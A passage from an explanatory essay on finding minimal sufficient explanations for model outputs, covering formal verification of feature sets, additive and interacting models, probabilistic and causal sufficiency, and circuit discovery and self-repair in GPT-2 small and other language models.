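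Removing redundant features takes little computation. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program walks down the tree. It follows the input's actual answer when a question concerns a feature in the set, and every branch when it doesn't. If any route leads to a different output, the set is insufficient. The deletion procedure's running time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features, and it was negligible in the experiments. Izza and colleagues argue that the shorter explanation would help a physician concentrate on the symptoms that matter. That is plausible, but they counted conditions in their experiments and didn't test the explanations on readers.

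They also choose to search only among the features on the path, which limits the explanation to features the tree actually tested. For example, the tree skips a long follow-up post by an unknown author after testing only its length. The thread and the author would also have been sufficient, since the tree skips short posts with those properties too. A search over all the features could therefore return the thread and the author, which the tree never tested for this post. Similarly, it could return the guarantor when a program has already approved a loan based on income and debt.

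### Guarantees for neural networks

A neural network has no short list of paths to check, so we need a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a region. To check a set of features S, we fix the features in S at their actual values and let the rest vary. The verifier then tries to prove that the output is the same for all of these inputs, or to find one where it differs.

Many verifiers work by calculating bounds. In the loan network, if we hold only the guarantor fixed, the first neuron's activation is between 0 and 1, and the second's is exactly 1. The total is between 1 and 2, so it never falls below the threshold of 1, and the guarantor is sufficient. In larger networks the bounds are often wider than the true range, because the calculation doesn't fully account for how neurons depend on each other. Such a verifier may fail to certify a sufficient set, but it never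 certifies an insufficient one. The deletion procedure may therefore keep features it could have removed, but the set it returns is still sufficient.

Verifiers usually let each free feature move only a short distance from its actual value, which makes the proofs easier and the claim weaker. A pixel that such an explanation leaves out is one whose small changes cannot affect the output, even in combination with small changes to the other free pixels. A large change still might. (The choice of replacement values comes up again in testing explanations.)

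Finding a minimal set is hard in theory. The deletion procedure needs to verify the network once for each feature, and exact verification is NP-hard, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Finding a smallest set is harder still, because we have to search for a set that preserves the output however the remaining features are filled in. Bassan and colleagues report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a smallest set is NP-hard even for decision trees, where a minimal set is easy to find, and that for neural networks it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

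Some networks have a structure that makes the task much easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each feature passes through its own small network and the model adds up the results. The loan rule can be written as an additive score. An applicant gets two points for a guarantor, one for a steady income, one for low debt and none for the postcode, and anyone with at least two points is approved. Our applicant has four, so she can lose two and still be approved. Leaving a field free can lose her at most the points she has for it. To free as many fields as possible, we start with those worth the fewest points, which means the postcode (none) and then income and debt (one each). This uses up her two spare points and leaves the guarantor as the smallest sufficient set. Freeing the guarantor first would have used up both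 points at once.

In a neural additive model, a verifier bounds how much each feature could weaken the prediction in the worst case. It tightens these bounds until it can rank the features, and it can do this for all of them in parallel. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the point in the ranking where the remaining features stop being sufficient. Each step halves the list, so thirty features need only about five checks of the whole model.

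On a breast cancer dataset, the new algorithm found explanations with an average of 4.0 features in 36 seconds, whereas ordinary deletion in column order left 16.6 features and took 635 seconds. Deletion can leave far fewer features if it follows a better order. On a credit dataset, it left 12.4 features in column order but 3.82 when ordered by a measure of how sensitive the output was to each feature, against a true minimum of 3.76. On a third dataset, of home-equity credit applications, the new algorithm was slower, taking 318 seconds to reach 5.6 features, while deletion took 146 seconds to reach 15.6 or 250 seconds to reach 9.5.

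Additive models cannot represent rules in which the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the staircase lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and adding separate points for each switch cannot reproduce this rule. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) let the model include small networks that take several features as input. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient set then becomes as hard as it is for networks in general, even with a fixed limit on how many features can interact at once.

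Efficient algorithms are still possible in two cases. In the first, the features fall into small groups and interact only within their own group, so an algorithm can treat each group as a single feature in an additive model and find a smallest sufficient set. The second case requires a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which the decision must hold even if small networks that share a feature receive different values for it. Suppose two networks both read a free feature, and their outputs are −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the decision stays the same. But if the first network received 0 while the second received 1, the total would be −4, and the stronger test would fail. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but the smallest one that passes may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

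Refaeli and colleagues tested both algorithms on nine datasets and compared them with deletion in two orders. With separate groups, their explanations were the smallest on all nine, as the theory guarantees, and their algorithm was the fastest on seven. For a German credit dataset, their average explanation used 31 per cent of the features and took 216 seconds, while deletion with the better of its orders used 55 per cent and took 1,620 seconds. For California house prices, their explanations used 15.7 per cent of the features, compared with 15.8 per cent for deletion, which was about five times faster. The stronger kind of sufficiency saved time on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

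For ordinary image classifiers, researchers settle for minimal sets and try to reduce the number of proofs. They cannot do this by testing every feature separately and removing all those that pass. In the loan example, the guarantor and the income would each pass, but together they form a contrastive set, so the approval is no longer guaranteed once both are removed.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes features in batches by keeping a budget, much as we did with the applicant's spare points. A verifier bounds the network's behaviour with a sum of separate contributions, one for each pixel. If a batch's worst-case contributions add up to no more than the model's margin over every rival label, the method can remove the whole batch. With fewer features left, the verifier can calculate tighter bounds, and the process repeats. The method then tests the remaining features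 one at a time, and a slower exact verifier can identify any that are still redundant.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared this with VeriX+, the strongest earlier method, on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Each free pixel could change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it:

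| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The combined method produced smaller explanations for three of the four networks, and larger ones for the third in the table. Either method can produce the smaller explanation, because each removes features in its own order, and that order determines which minimal set it reaches. In the last row, the exact verifier added 131 seconds and left the average size unchanged, so nearly all of the time was spent proving that no more features could be removed. Even the best result for the digits includes 114 of the 784 pixels, far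 too many to read as a list, though they could be displayed as a picture.

### Accepting a probability

A strict guarantee can require an explanation to include a feature because of a single unusual combination of the other features' values. The probabilistic version of sufficiency can avoid this. The best-known method that uses it is Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018), which looks for a small set of features such that, when their values are fixed, the prediction almost always stays the same. It estimates how often this happens by sampling.

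Probabilistic sufficiency isn't monotone. Suppose a coin toss fills in each field of the loan form that we don't hold fixed. Consider an applicant with unsteady income and low debt whom the model approved because he has a guarantor. If we hold nothing fixed, the model approves 62.5 per cent of forms. If we hold his unsteady income fixed, approval depends entirely on the guarantor, and the approval rate falls to 50 per cent. At a threshold of 60 per cent, the empty set is therefore sufficient, but adding income to it makes it insufficient.

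This breaks the deletion procedure. We start with all his fields except the postcode and try removing the guarantor first. Unsteady income and low debt alone preserve the approval only 50 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold, so we keep the guarantor. We then remove income and then debt. The procedure returns the guarantor, but now that income is gone, the guarantor could be removed too, because the empty set meets the threshold.

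A second pass would fix that case, but repeated passes don't always work. Suppose each switch of the staircase lamp is up 10 per cent of the time, and both are up now, so the lamp is off. Holding both switches fixed guarantees that it stays off. If we free either one, the lamp stays off only when that switch is up, which is 10 per cent of the time. If we free both, it is off 82 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the pair is sufficient and so is the empty set, but neither switch is sufficient alone, so removing one feature at a time can't get from the pair to the empty set. Finding even a minimal set is therefore NP-hard under the probabilistic definition, and Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this holds for decision trees too.

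Their own result is that the difficulty disappears when the explanation is about the model in general, averaged over all inputs. If we draw two settings of the lamp's switches at random, the lamp does the same thing in both 70 per cent of the time when the settings have nothing in common, 82 per cent when they agree on one switch, and 100 per cent when they agree on both. On average, knowing more never makes the output harder to predict. This restores monotonicity and makes it possible to find a minimal set quickly, even for a neural network, provided that a fixed dataset represents the possible inputs. It doesn't help our applicant, who wants to know about one decision.

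Sampling has another weakness, unrelated to the threshold. It can miss values at which a feature would reverse the decision, which can make an explanation look shorter than it should be. In their experiments on additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, then used a verifier to test the explanations. The explanations were smaller and much faster to compute. On the credit data, they had 2.7 features instead of 3.8 and took 5 seconds instead of 133. But only 31 per cent of them were sufficient, and only 25 per cent were on the home-equity data, because the samples had missed such values.

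### Features that influence each other

All of these methods vary some fields while holding others fixed. Anybody who can run the model can do this, but an applicant who acts on the explanation may not be able to, because in the real world, changing one feature often changes another. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency that are not equivalent when features affect one another.

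In his example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings is more than 225,000. Her savings are 30 per cent of her income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, so her total is 250,000 and she gets the loan.

Her income and deposit are weakly sufficient, meaning they produce the loan as long as nobody changes anything else. They are not directly sufficient, because they do not produce the loan for every value of the other features. If she hears that her income and deposit are enough, she may spend 20,000 of her savings. Her total would then fall to 150,000 and the bank would refuse her. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient because they secure the loan at any income.

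Beckers's third kind, strong sufficiency, lies between the two. It allows some features to keep responding to others as normal, but the explanation must name those features. Here the explanation would be that her income and deposit are enough as long as she leaves her savings alone. Beckers applies the non-redundancy condition to both parts, so a good explanation names no unnecessary features or provisos.

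Such an explanation can be minimal and still be bad advice. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out and save the building. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building's survival, and the set is minimal because the fire is its only member, but starting fires is a bad way to protect buildings. Beckers doesn't count the fire as a cause of the building's survival, because without a fire the building would have survived whether or not the sprinklers worked.

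Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency coincide if no input has a causal influence on another. The other inputs can then take any combination of values whether or not anyone intervenes, so it makes no difference whether we set them or leave them alone. An auditor who types values into the bank's form is in this situation, and the deletion procedure gives the auditor a correct account of the model. Applicants rarely are. In Beckers's example, everyone with savings above 1,000,000 rents a safety deposit box, so a model might learn to approve anyone who has one. The box would then be a good explanation of the model's output, and an Anchors-style search could return it, but renting a box would not make an applicant creditworthy.

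Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, reach a related result about whether the features in a minimal sufficient set are causes. Suppose that B determines A, and that C happens if either of them does. A is sufficient for C, and it is minimal because it is a single fact. But on their definition A isn't part of any cause of C, because changing B alone prevents C, while changing A alone doesn't. They show that this cannot happen when the inputs are causally independent, as they assume for the pixels of an image, and some weaker conditions hold. Their proof takes a smallest change that would reverse the output, which is a contrastive set, and shows that it must include a member of the sufficient set.

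## Finding a minimal set of internal components

The minimal sets we have found so far consist of inputs, such as form fields or pixels. We can also ask which parts inside a model were enough to produce its output. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out some behaviour. In the loan model, the second neuron copies the guarantor field and is enough to approve our applicant without the first neuron, so it is a circuit for that approval.

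### How the search works

Most searches for a circuit follow the same steps:

1. Choose which components the answer may name (neurons, attention heads or the connections between them) and which inputs it has to cover.
2. Pick some components to leave out, and replace their activity. Ablation replaces it with a fixed value, such as zero or an average. Patching replaces it with the component's activity on another input.
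3. Run the model with these replacements and compare the result with the original output. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit.
4. If the match is good enough, leave those components out for good and try to leave out more.

We have to replace the missing activity with some value because later components need a numerical input, and a bad choice can hide the components we are looking for. Suppose the bank's applicants are spread evenly over the eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor, and we replace each missing neuron's activation with its average. Over all applicants, the averages are 0.25 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. They add up to 0.75, so a circuit with no neurons refuses our applicant, as it should. But over approved applicants only, the averages are 0.4 and 0.8. These add up to 1.2, so the empty circuit approves her.

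Van Breda and Acar (2026) met a similar problem in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a model that reads data points and writes a formula to fit them, and wanted to know which components make it write a plus sign. They replaced each component's activity with its average over altered inputs that called for other operations. When they did this to every component in the part of the model that reads the data, the plus sign was still among the three most likely symbols 99 per cent of the time, so by that measure there was nothing left for a circuit to explain. For the logarithm, their circuits had between 47 and 84 components, depending on which replacement they used and how they measured the match.

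### The indirect-object circuit

Much of the later work on circuits uses one example from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small scores the right name above the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the right name's logit minus the other name's, which averages 3.56.

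The components they considered were the model's 144 attention heads, taken separately at each position in the sentence. To leave a head out, they replaced its activity with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps what all the sentences share, such as their grammar, but loses the information about which name occurs twice. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have kept too much, because every one of them repeats a name. (We made the same mistake when we averaged over approved applicants.)

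They then worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on. At each stage they used path patching, which replaces a head's activity only along chosen connections. This separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and includes about 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a position. In its main route, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and others use this information to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over if the name movers are missing.

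The 26 heads are not enough by themselves. GPT-2 small also has layers of ordinary neurons between its layers of heads, and Wang and colleagues left all of these running. When they knocked out every neuron layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore identifies which heads matter, given everything else in the model.

They proposed three criteria for judging it. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is running, let M be the whole model, and let C∖K be the circuit without the heads in K.

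- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same heads, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K in C.
- **Minimality:** every head v in C matters in some situation, so there is some K in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In our applicant's approval, the second neuron alone is a faithful circuit but an incomplete one. If we knock it out, the circuit has nothing left, while the full model still approves her through the first neuron. The two neurons together are complete. They are also minimal in this sense, because removing either one changes the outcome once the other is gone. A neuron that only read the postcode would fail this test of minimality.

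So Wang and colleagues use "minimality" in a different sense. A minimal sufficient set can't contain both neurons, since either is enough. Their criterion removes irrelevant parts but keeps duplicate causes, which completeness requires. It resembles the way philosophers repair the everyday test for causes, by applying it in altered circumstances.

The circuit of 26 heads scored well on faithfulness, keeping 87 per cent of the model's performance, with a gap of 0.46. Each head also passed the minimality test, though for some, removal changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The results on completeness were mixed. The circuit and the model still performed similarly after random sets of heads, or a whole class, were removed from both. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets whose removal would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09,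 or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

They also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did. But removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete. Judging the two circuits by faithfulness and size alone would have favored the less complete one.

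Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should lead it to make more errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without them. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

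### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, return to the stricter idea that removing anything from a circuit should break the match. They distinguish four versions and illustrate them with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Node v₁ copies x₂. Nodes v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Nodes v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when exactly one input is 1. Node v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of the nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

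| x₁, x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. We count a missing node as 0 and accept a circuit only if it gives the right output in all four rows. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 pass. The last column below shows how many of those 16 meet each standard.

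| Grade | Requirement | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one node breaks the match | v₁, v₆ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Smallest | No matching set has fewer nodes | v₁ | 1 |

The set of v₁ and v₆ is quasi-minimal because v₁ is necessary, although v₆ is not. The set of v₁, v₂ and v₃ looks better because we can't remove any single component. If we remove v₁, the other two cancel and the output is always 0. If we remove only v₂ or only v₃, nothing cancels the other, and the output is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. But we can remove v₂ and v₃ together, since v₁ alone gives the right output.

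Together, v₂ and v₄ give x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which is x₂. Neither gives x₂ alone, so {v₂, v₄} is a subset-minimal sufficient set. It is still twice the size of the smallest sufficient set, {v₁}. The other subset-minimal sets are {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}.

Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as an example of a set that reaches only the weakest grade, but this set is also locally minimal. Removing v₁ makes the output always 0, and removing any of the other four nodes leaves its partner with nothing to cancel it.

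The deletion procedure fails on this example. If we start with all six nodes and try to remove one at a time, we can remove only v₆, whatever order we use. That leaves five nodes, although v₁ alone would be enough. This can't happen with input features under the strict definition, because sufficiency is monotone there. Here, v₁ alone matches the network, but v₁ and v₂ together don't, because restoring v₂ brings back its contribution while v₃, which should cancel it, is still fixed at 0.

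A higher grade usually takes more checks. The table shows how many each search needs for n components, and for a network with 34.

| Search | Checks | With 34 components | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 6 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass of deletion | n | 34 | Subset-minimal if the match is monotone |
| Repeated passes until nothing can go | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | Locally minimal |
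| Trying every set | 2ⁿ | about 17 billion | Smallest |

Binary search puts the components in a fixed order. Removing none of them keeps the match and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point in the order one more removal breaks the match. The search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. The method is quick but can keep many components that could still be removed. With the six nodes in numerical order, it removes nothing. Without monotonicity, a single pass of deletion reaches a quasi-minimal set at some point but may not end with one.

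If the match is monotone, we can find a smallest circuit without trying every set. Hadad and colleagues do this using the relation between sufficient and contrastive sets of features. They define a blocking set as a group of components that always breaks the match when the whole group is left out, so every matching circuit includes at least one of its members. A smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is therefore a smallest circuit. For 34 components, finding all the blocking sets with up to three members takes at most 6,579 checks, which can run in parallel. If the search misses larger blocking sets, the resulting set may be too small to match, but no matching circuit can have fewer components.

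Another way to avoid the trap is to search over whole sets of components instead of removing components one by one. Van Breda and Acar's algorithm generates candidate sets, scores each by its size plus a penalty for poor performance, and then generates more sets like the best ones. A final round of single removals rarely shrank the set further. This search can go directly from five nodes to one, but it isn't guaranteed to.

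### Circuits with proofs

A circuit that matches the model on a few test inputs may fail on nearly identical ones. Hadad and colleagues rule this out by joining the model and the circuit into one larger network and using a verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. One version of the proof covers every input within a small distance of the test inputs, with the missing components set to zero. Another keeps the test inputs fixed and lets the missing components take any activity they would have on a nearby input.

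They tested the first version on four small image networks, using deletion to find circuits for groups of images. For the classifiers, each group was three images of the same class. The components were neurons in the digit network and, in the other networks, filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked circuits only on the test images, then used the verifier to count how many of those circuits also worked on nearby images.

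| Images | Components | Size without proof | Share that held up | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The searches without proofs took less than a second, but most of their circuits failed on some nearby image. Adding a few more components fixed this. The number needed depends on how much variation the proof has to cover. For the digits, allowing each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average circuit size from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network.

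For the second version, the circuits with proofs were about the same size as those without. On the digits they were smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation, and only 58 per cent of the zero-ablation circuits held up. On the photographs, the circuits with proofs contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

The digit circuits were smaller even though a proof is a stricter test, because a missing neuron that takes its activity from an almost identical image still carries most of the information it had. Replacing its activity with zero is often a more drastic change. The second guarantee therefore shows only that small changes in the missing components were unimportant to the output, not that the components themselves were. In a later experiment that combined both guarantees, the verifier once accepted a circuit with no components, which Hadad and colleagues excluded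 from their results.

Combining the guarantees can also make the match monotone, so that one pass of deletion yields a subset-minimal circuit. This requires that the range of replacements include the range of inputs, and that the missing components be free to mix activity from different inputs. Restoring a component then only narrows the possibilities, so it cannot break the match. The second condition is demanding because it allows combinations of activity that no single input produces. In the XOR network, for example, it allows v₂ and v₃ to differ, although every input gives them the same value. On single digit images, deletion sometimes found a circuit whose size equalled the lower bound from the blocking sets, so no smaller circuit was possible.

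Verifiers can't yet handle large language models. For those, researchers have to rely on tests with sample prompts.

### Why a task circuit may not explain one answer

Wang and colleagues averaged over thousands of sentences, which is reasonable for explaining how GPT-2 small usually finds the indirect object but may not explain why it wrote "John" on one occasion. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits also reproduce the model's errors. The circuit of 26 heads matched 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 15.2 per cent of its errors. Three circuits from automated searches matched at least 97.3 per cent of the correct answers and at most 41.7 per cent of the errors.

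The model makes so few errors on this task that a circuit can miss nearly all of them and still have an excellent average. But their rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits miss them. In a test with harder science questions, 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of the correct answers and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

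Errors may also be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close calls, so a small disturbance can change the output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. Several of the gaps between them shrank, but all the gaps on the indirect-object task remained.

They then started from the 26 heads and added heads at particular positions if doing so helped to reproduce the model's errors. On 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong, 63 additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one sentence, the restored heads changed where the name movers attended, and the circuit then produced "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the model had. A component with little effect on average can therefore determine a single answer, but a search that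 prunes by average effect will remove it.

A model can reach even correct answers in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Whenever an attention head attends to a word, the method looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to that word. This makes the result more like a contrastive set than a sufficient one. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into distinct groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia, another small language model, depended more on the wording. A circuit for the task as a whole blends these groups together.

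### Query circuits

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a circuit that is sufficient for one prompt. Their circuits are sets of connections within the model, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. They start with a standard method that compares the prompt with an altered version. For a multiple-choice question, the altered version keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" For each connection, the method estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried its signal from the altered prompt instead. It then keeps a fixed number of connections with the highest estimates.

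This works less well for a single prompt than for a whole task. A circuit of 1,000 connections for the whole indirect-object task recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits of that size for single prompts from the task recovered less than half on average. Wu and Barez suggest two reasons. The estimates of each connection's contribution are noisy, and averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. The method also scores each connection separately, although a connection's contribution depends on which others are present.

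Single prompts need a different measure of faithfulness too. Let L be how strongly the output favours the right answer over the wrong ones, q the prompt and q′ its altered version. The score of a circuit C is

1 − min( |L(M(q)) − L(C(q))| / |L(M(q)) − L(M(q′))|, 1 ).

A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as much as the model does. A score of 0 means that the two differ by at least as much as the model's results on the original and altered prompts. On one marketing question, L was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model with the altered prompt and 0.10 for a circuit. The circuit scored 0 because it differed from the model by 0.14, while the model's results on the two prompts differed by only 0.12. On an older measure, the fraction of performance recovered, the circuit scored 2.15. That measure gives higher scores to circuits that do better than the model, which doesn't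 help explain what the model did.

To find better circuits, Wu and Barez take up to nine paraphrases of the prompt, estimate the importance of every connection on each version, and build a circuit from each set of estimates. They then run all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest score. For the indirect-object task, the "paraphrases" are other sentences with different names, and for arithmetic they are the same sum with the numbers in a different order.

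Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model from Meta, has 386,713 connections. Circuits with 5,000 of them, or 1.3 per cent, had an average score of about 0.6 on nine subjects from a collection of exam questions. The standard method needed 200,000 connections, more than half the model, to do as well. In a larger model with about 1.6 million connections, circuits with 5,000 reached a score of 0.4 on astronomy questions, which the standard method didn't reach with 300,000.

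Picking the best of ten circuits will raise the score even if all ten are arbitrary. Wu and Barez therefore tested the best of ten random circuits on the astronomy questions. Their scores stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, so luck doesn't account for the result. In another test, on 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly predicted one gender, they switched off gender-related internal features in the best and worst of ten circuits. The difference between the logits for "he" and "she" shrank by 0.81 with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst, so higher-scoring circuits do seem to identify parts that matter more.

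Wu and Barez also ran the connections left out of each circuit on their own. If a circuit contains what the model needed for its answer, the rest of the model should fail without it. The leftover connections scored close to random circuits, at about 0.1 to 0.2 for multiple-choice questions, which Wu and Barez take as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But the leftover connections did equally badly when the circuit came from the standard method and was itself unfaithful, so their low score doesn't show that the circuit is the right one. It shows that the model needs the circuit as a whole, though many of the circuit's connections could still be redundant.

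The method does not remove such connections. It fixes the size of the circuit in advance and never tests whether a smaller part would give the same score, so a query circuit may not be even locally minimal. Even 5,000 connections are too many for a person to follow without further simplification. Each circuit also explains only one token (a word or part of a word), such as the letter of the chosen option.

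## What to report when several minimal explanations fit

Requiring an explanation to be minimal removes its redundant parts, but can still leave several explanations. Our applicant's approval has two minimal sufficient sets, the guarantor alone and the combination of steady income and low debt. Larger problems can have far more. The only restriction is that no minimal set can contain another, so a problem with twelve parts could have as many as 924 minimal sets, one for every possible group of six.

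Several minimal explanations may fit because the input contains duplicate causes, as our applicant's form does. The model may also have a backup, a part that does nothing unless another part fails. In the rewritten loan program that checks income and debt first, the guarantor field is a backup. Or two people may report different explanations only because their searches returned different, equally good sets. Our procedure, for example, returned either the guarantor or the applicant's finances, depending on the order of deletion. These cases call for different reports because a duplicate cause contributed to the output and a backup didn't, while we may learn nothing about the model from a difference between two searches.

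### Listing every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations and test each one. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two inputs. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 circuits gave the right output every time.

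They then tried to interpret each circuit by working out which logic gate each neuron computes. This is often ambiguous. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

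These totals are too high as counts of minimal explanations. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that matched the network, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with unnecessary parts added. But they report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt we should reject an entirely different circuit just because it has one more node.

Having several explanations is only a problem if they conflict. "The guarantor was enough" and "her finances were enough" are both true, so we can report them together. But "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" are conflicting descriptions of the same part. Méloux and colleagues point out that somebody who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that works, but somebody who wants to know which algorithm it runs would have to choose.

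### Self-repair

Backup heads complicate the study of GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. The right name's original lead of 2.57 logits over the other name changed by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described this kind of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for removed ones, and called it the Hydra effect.

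Self-repair makes two kinds of component look unimportant when we remove them one at a time. The main heads seem dispensable because the backups make up for them, and the backups seem dispensable because the main heads are still working. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines each component separately in the intact model. They therefore test each component twice:

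growth = (effect of removing it once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present).

An irrelevant component has no effect either time, so its growth is zero. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by growth, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model. To check that the result depended on which heads they had removed, they repeated the test with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the 94 per cent figure fell to 40 per cent.

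Growth doesn't always distinguish a backup from a duplicate cause. In the loan model, removing the guarantor's neuron affects the decision only if we also remove the neuron for income and debt, so the guarantor's neuron has high growth even though it was active before we removed anything. We have to look at what a component was doing in the original run to tell which it is.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that look like dormant backups are often already active. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the right answer's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. If we remove the first component, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 3. The later component seems to have compensated for the loss, but it has only stopped lowering the score. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

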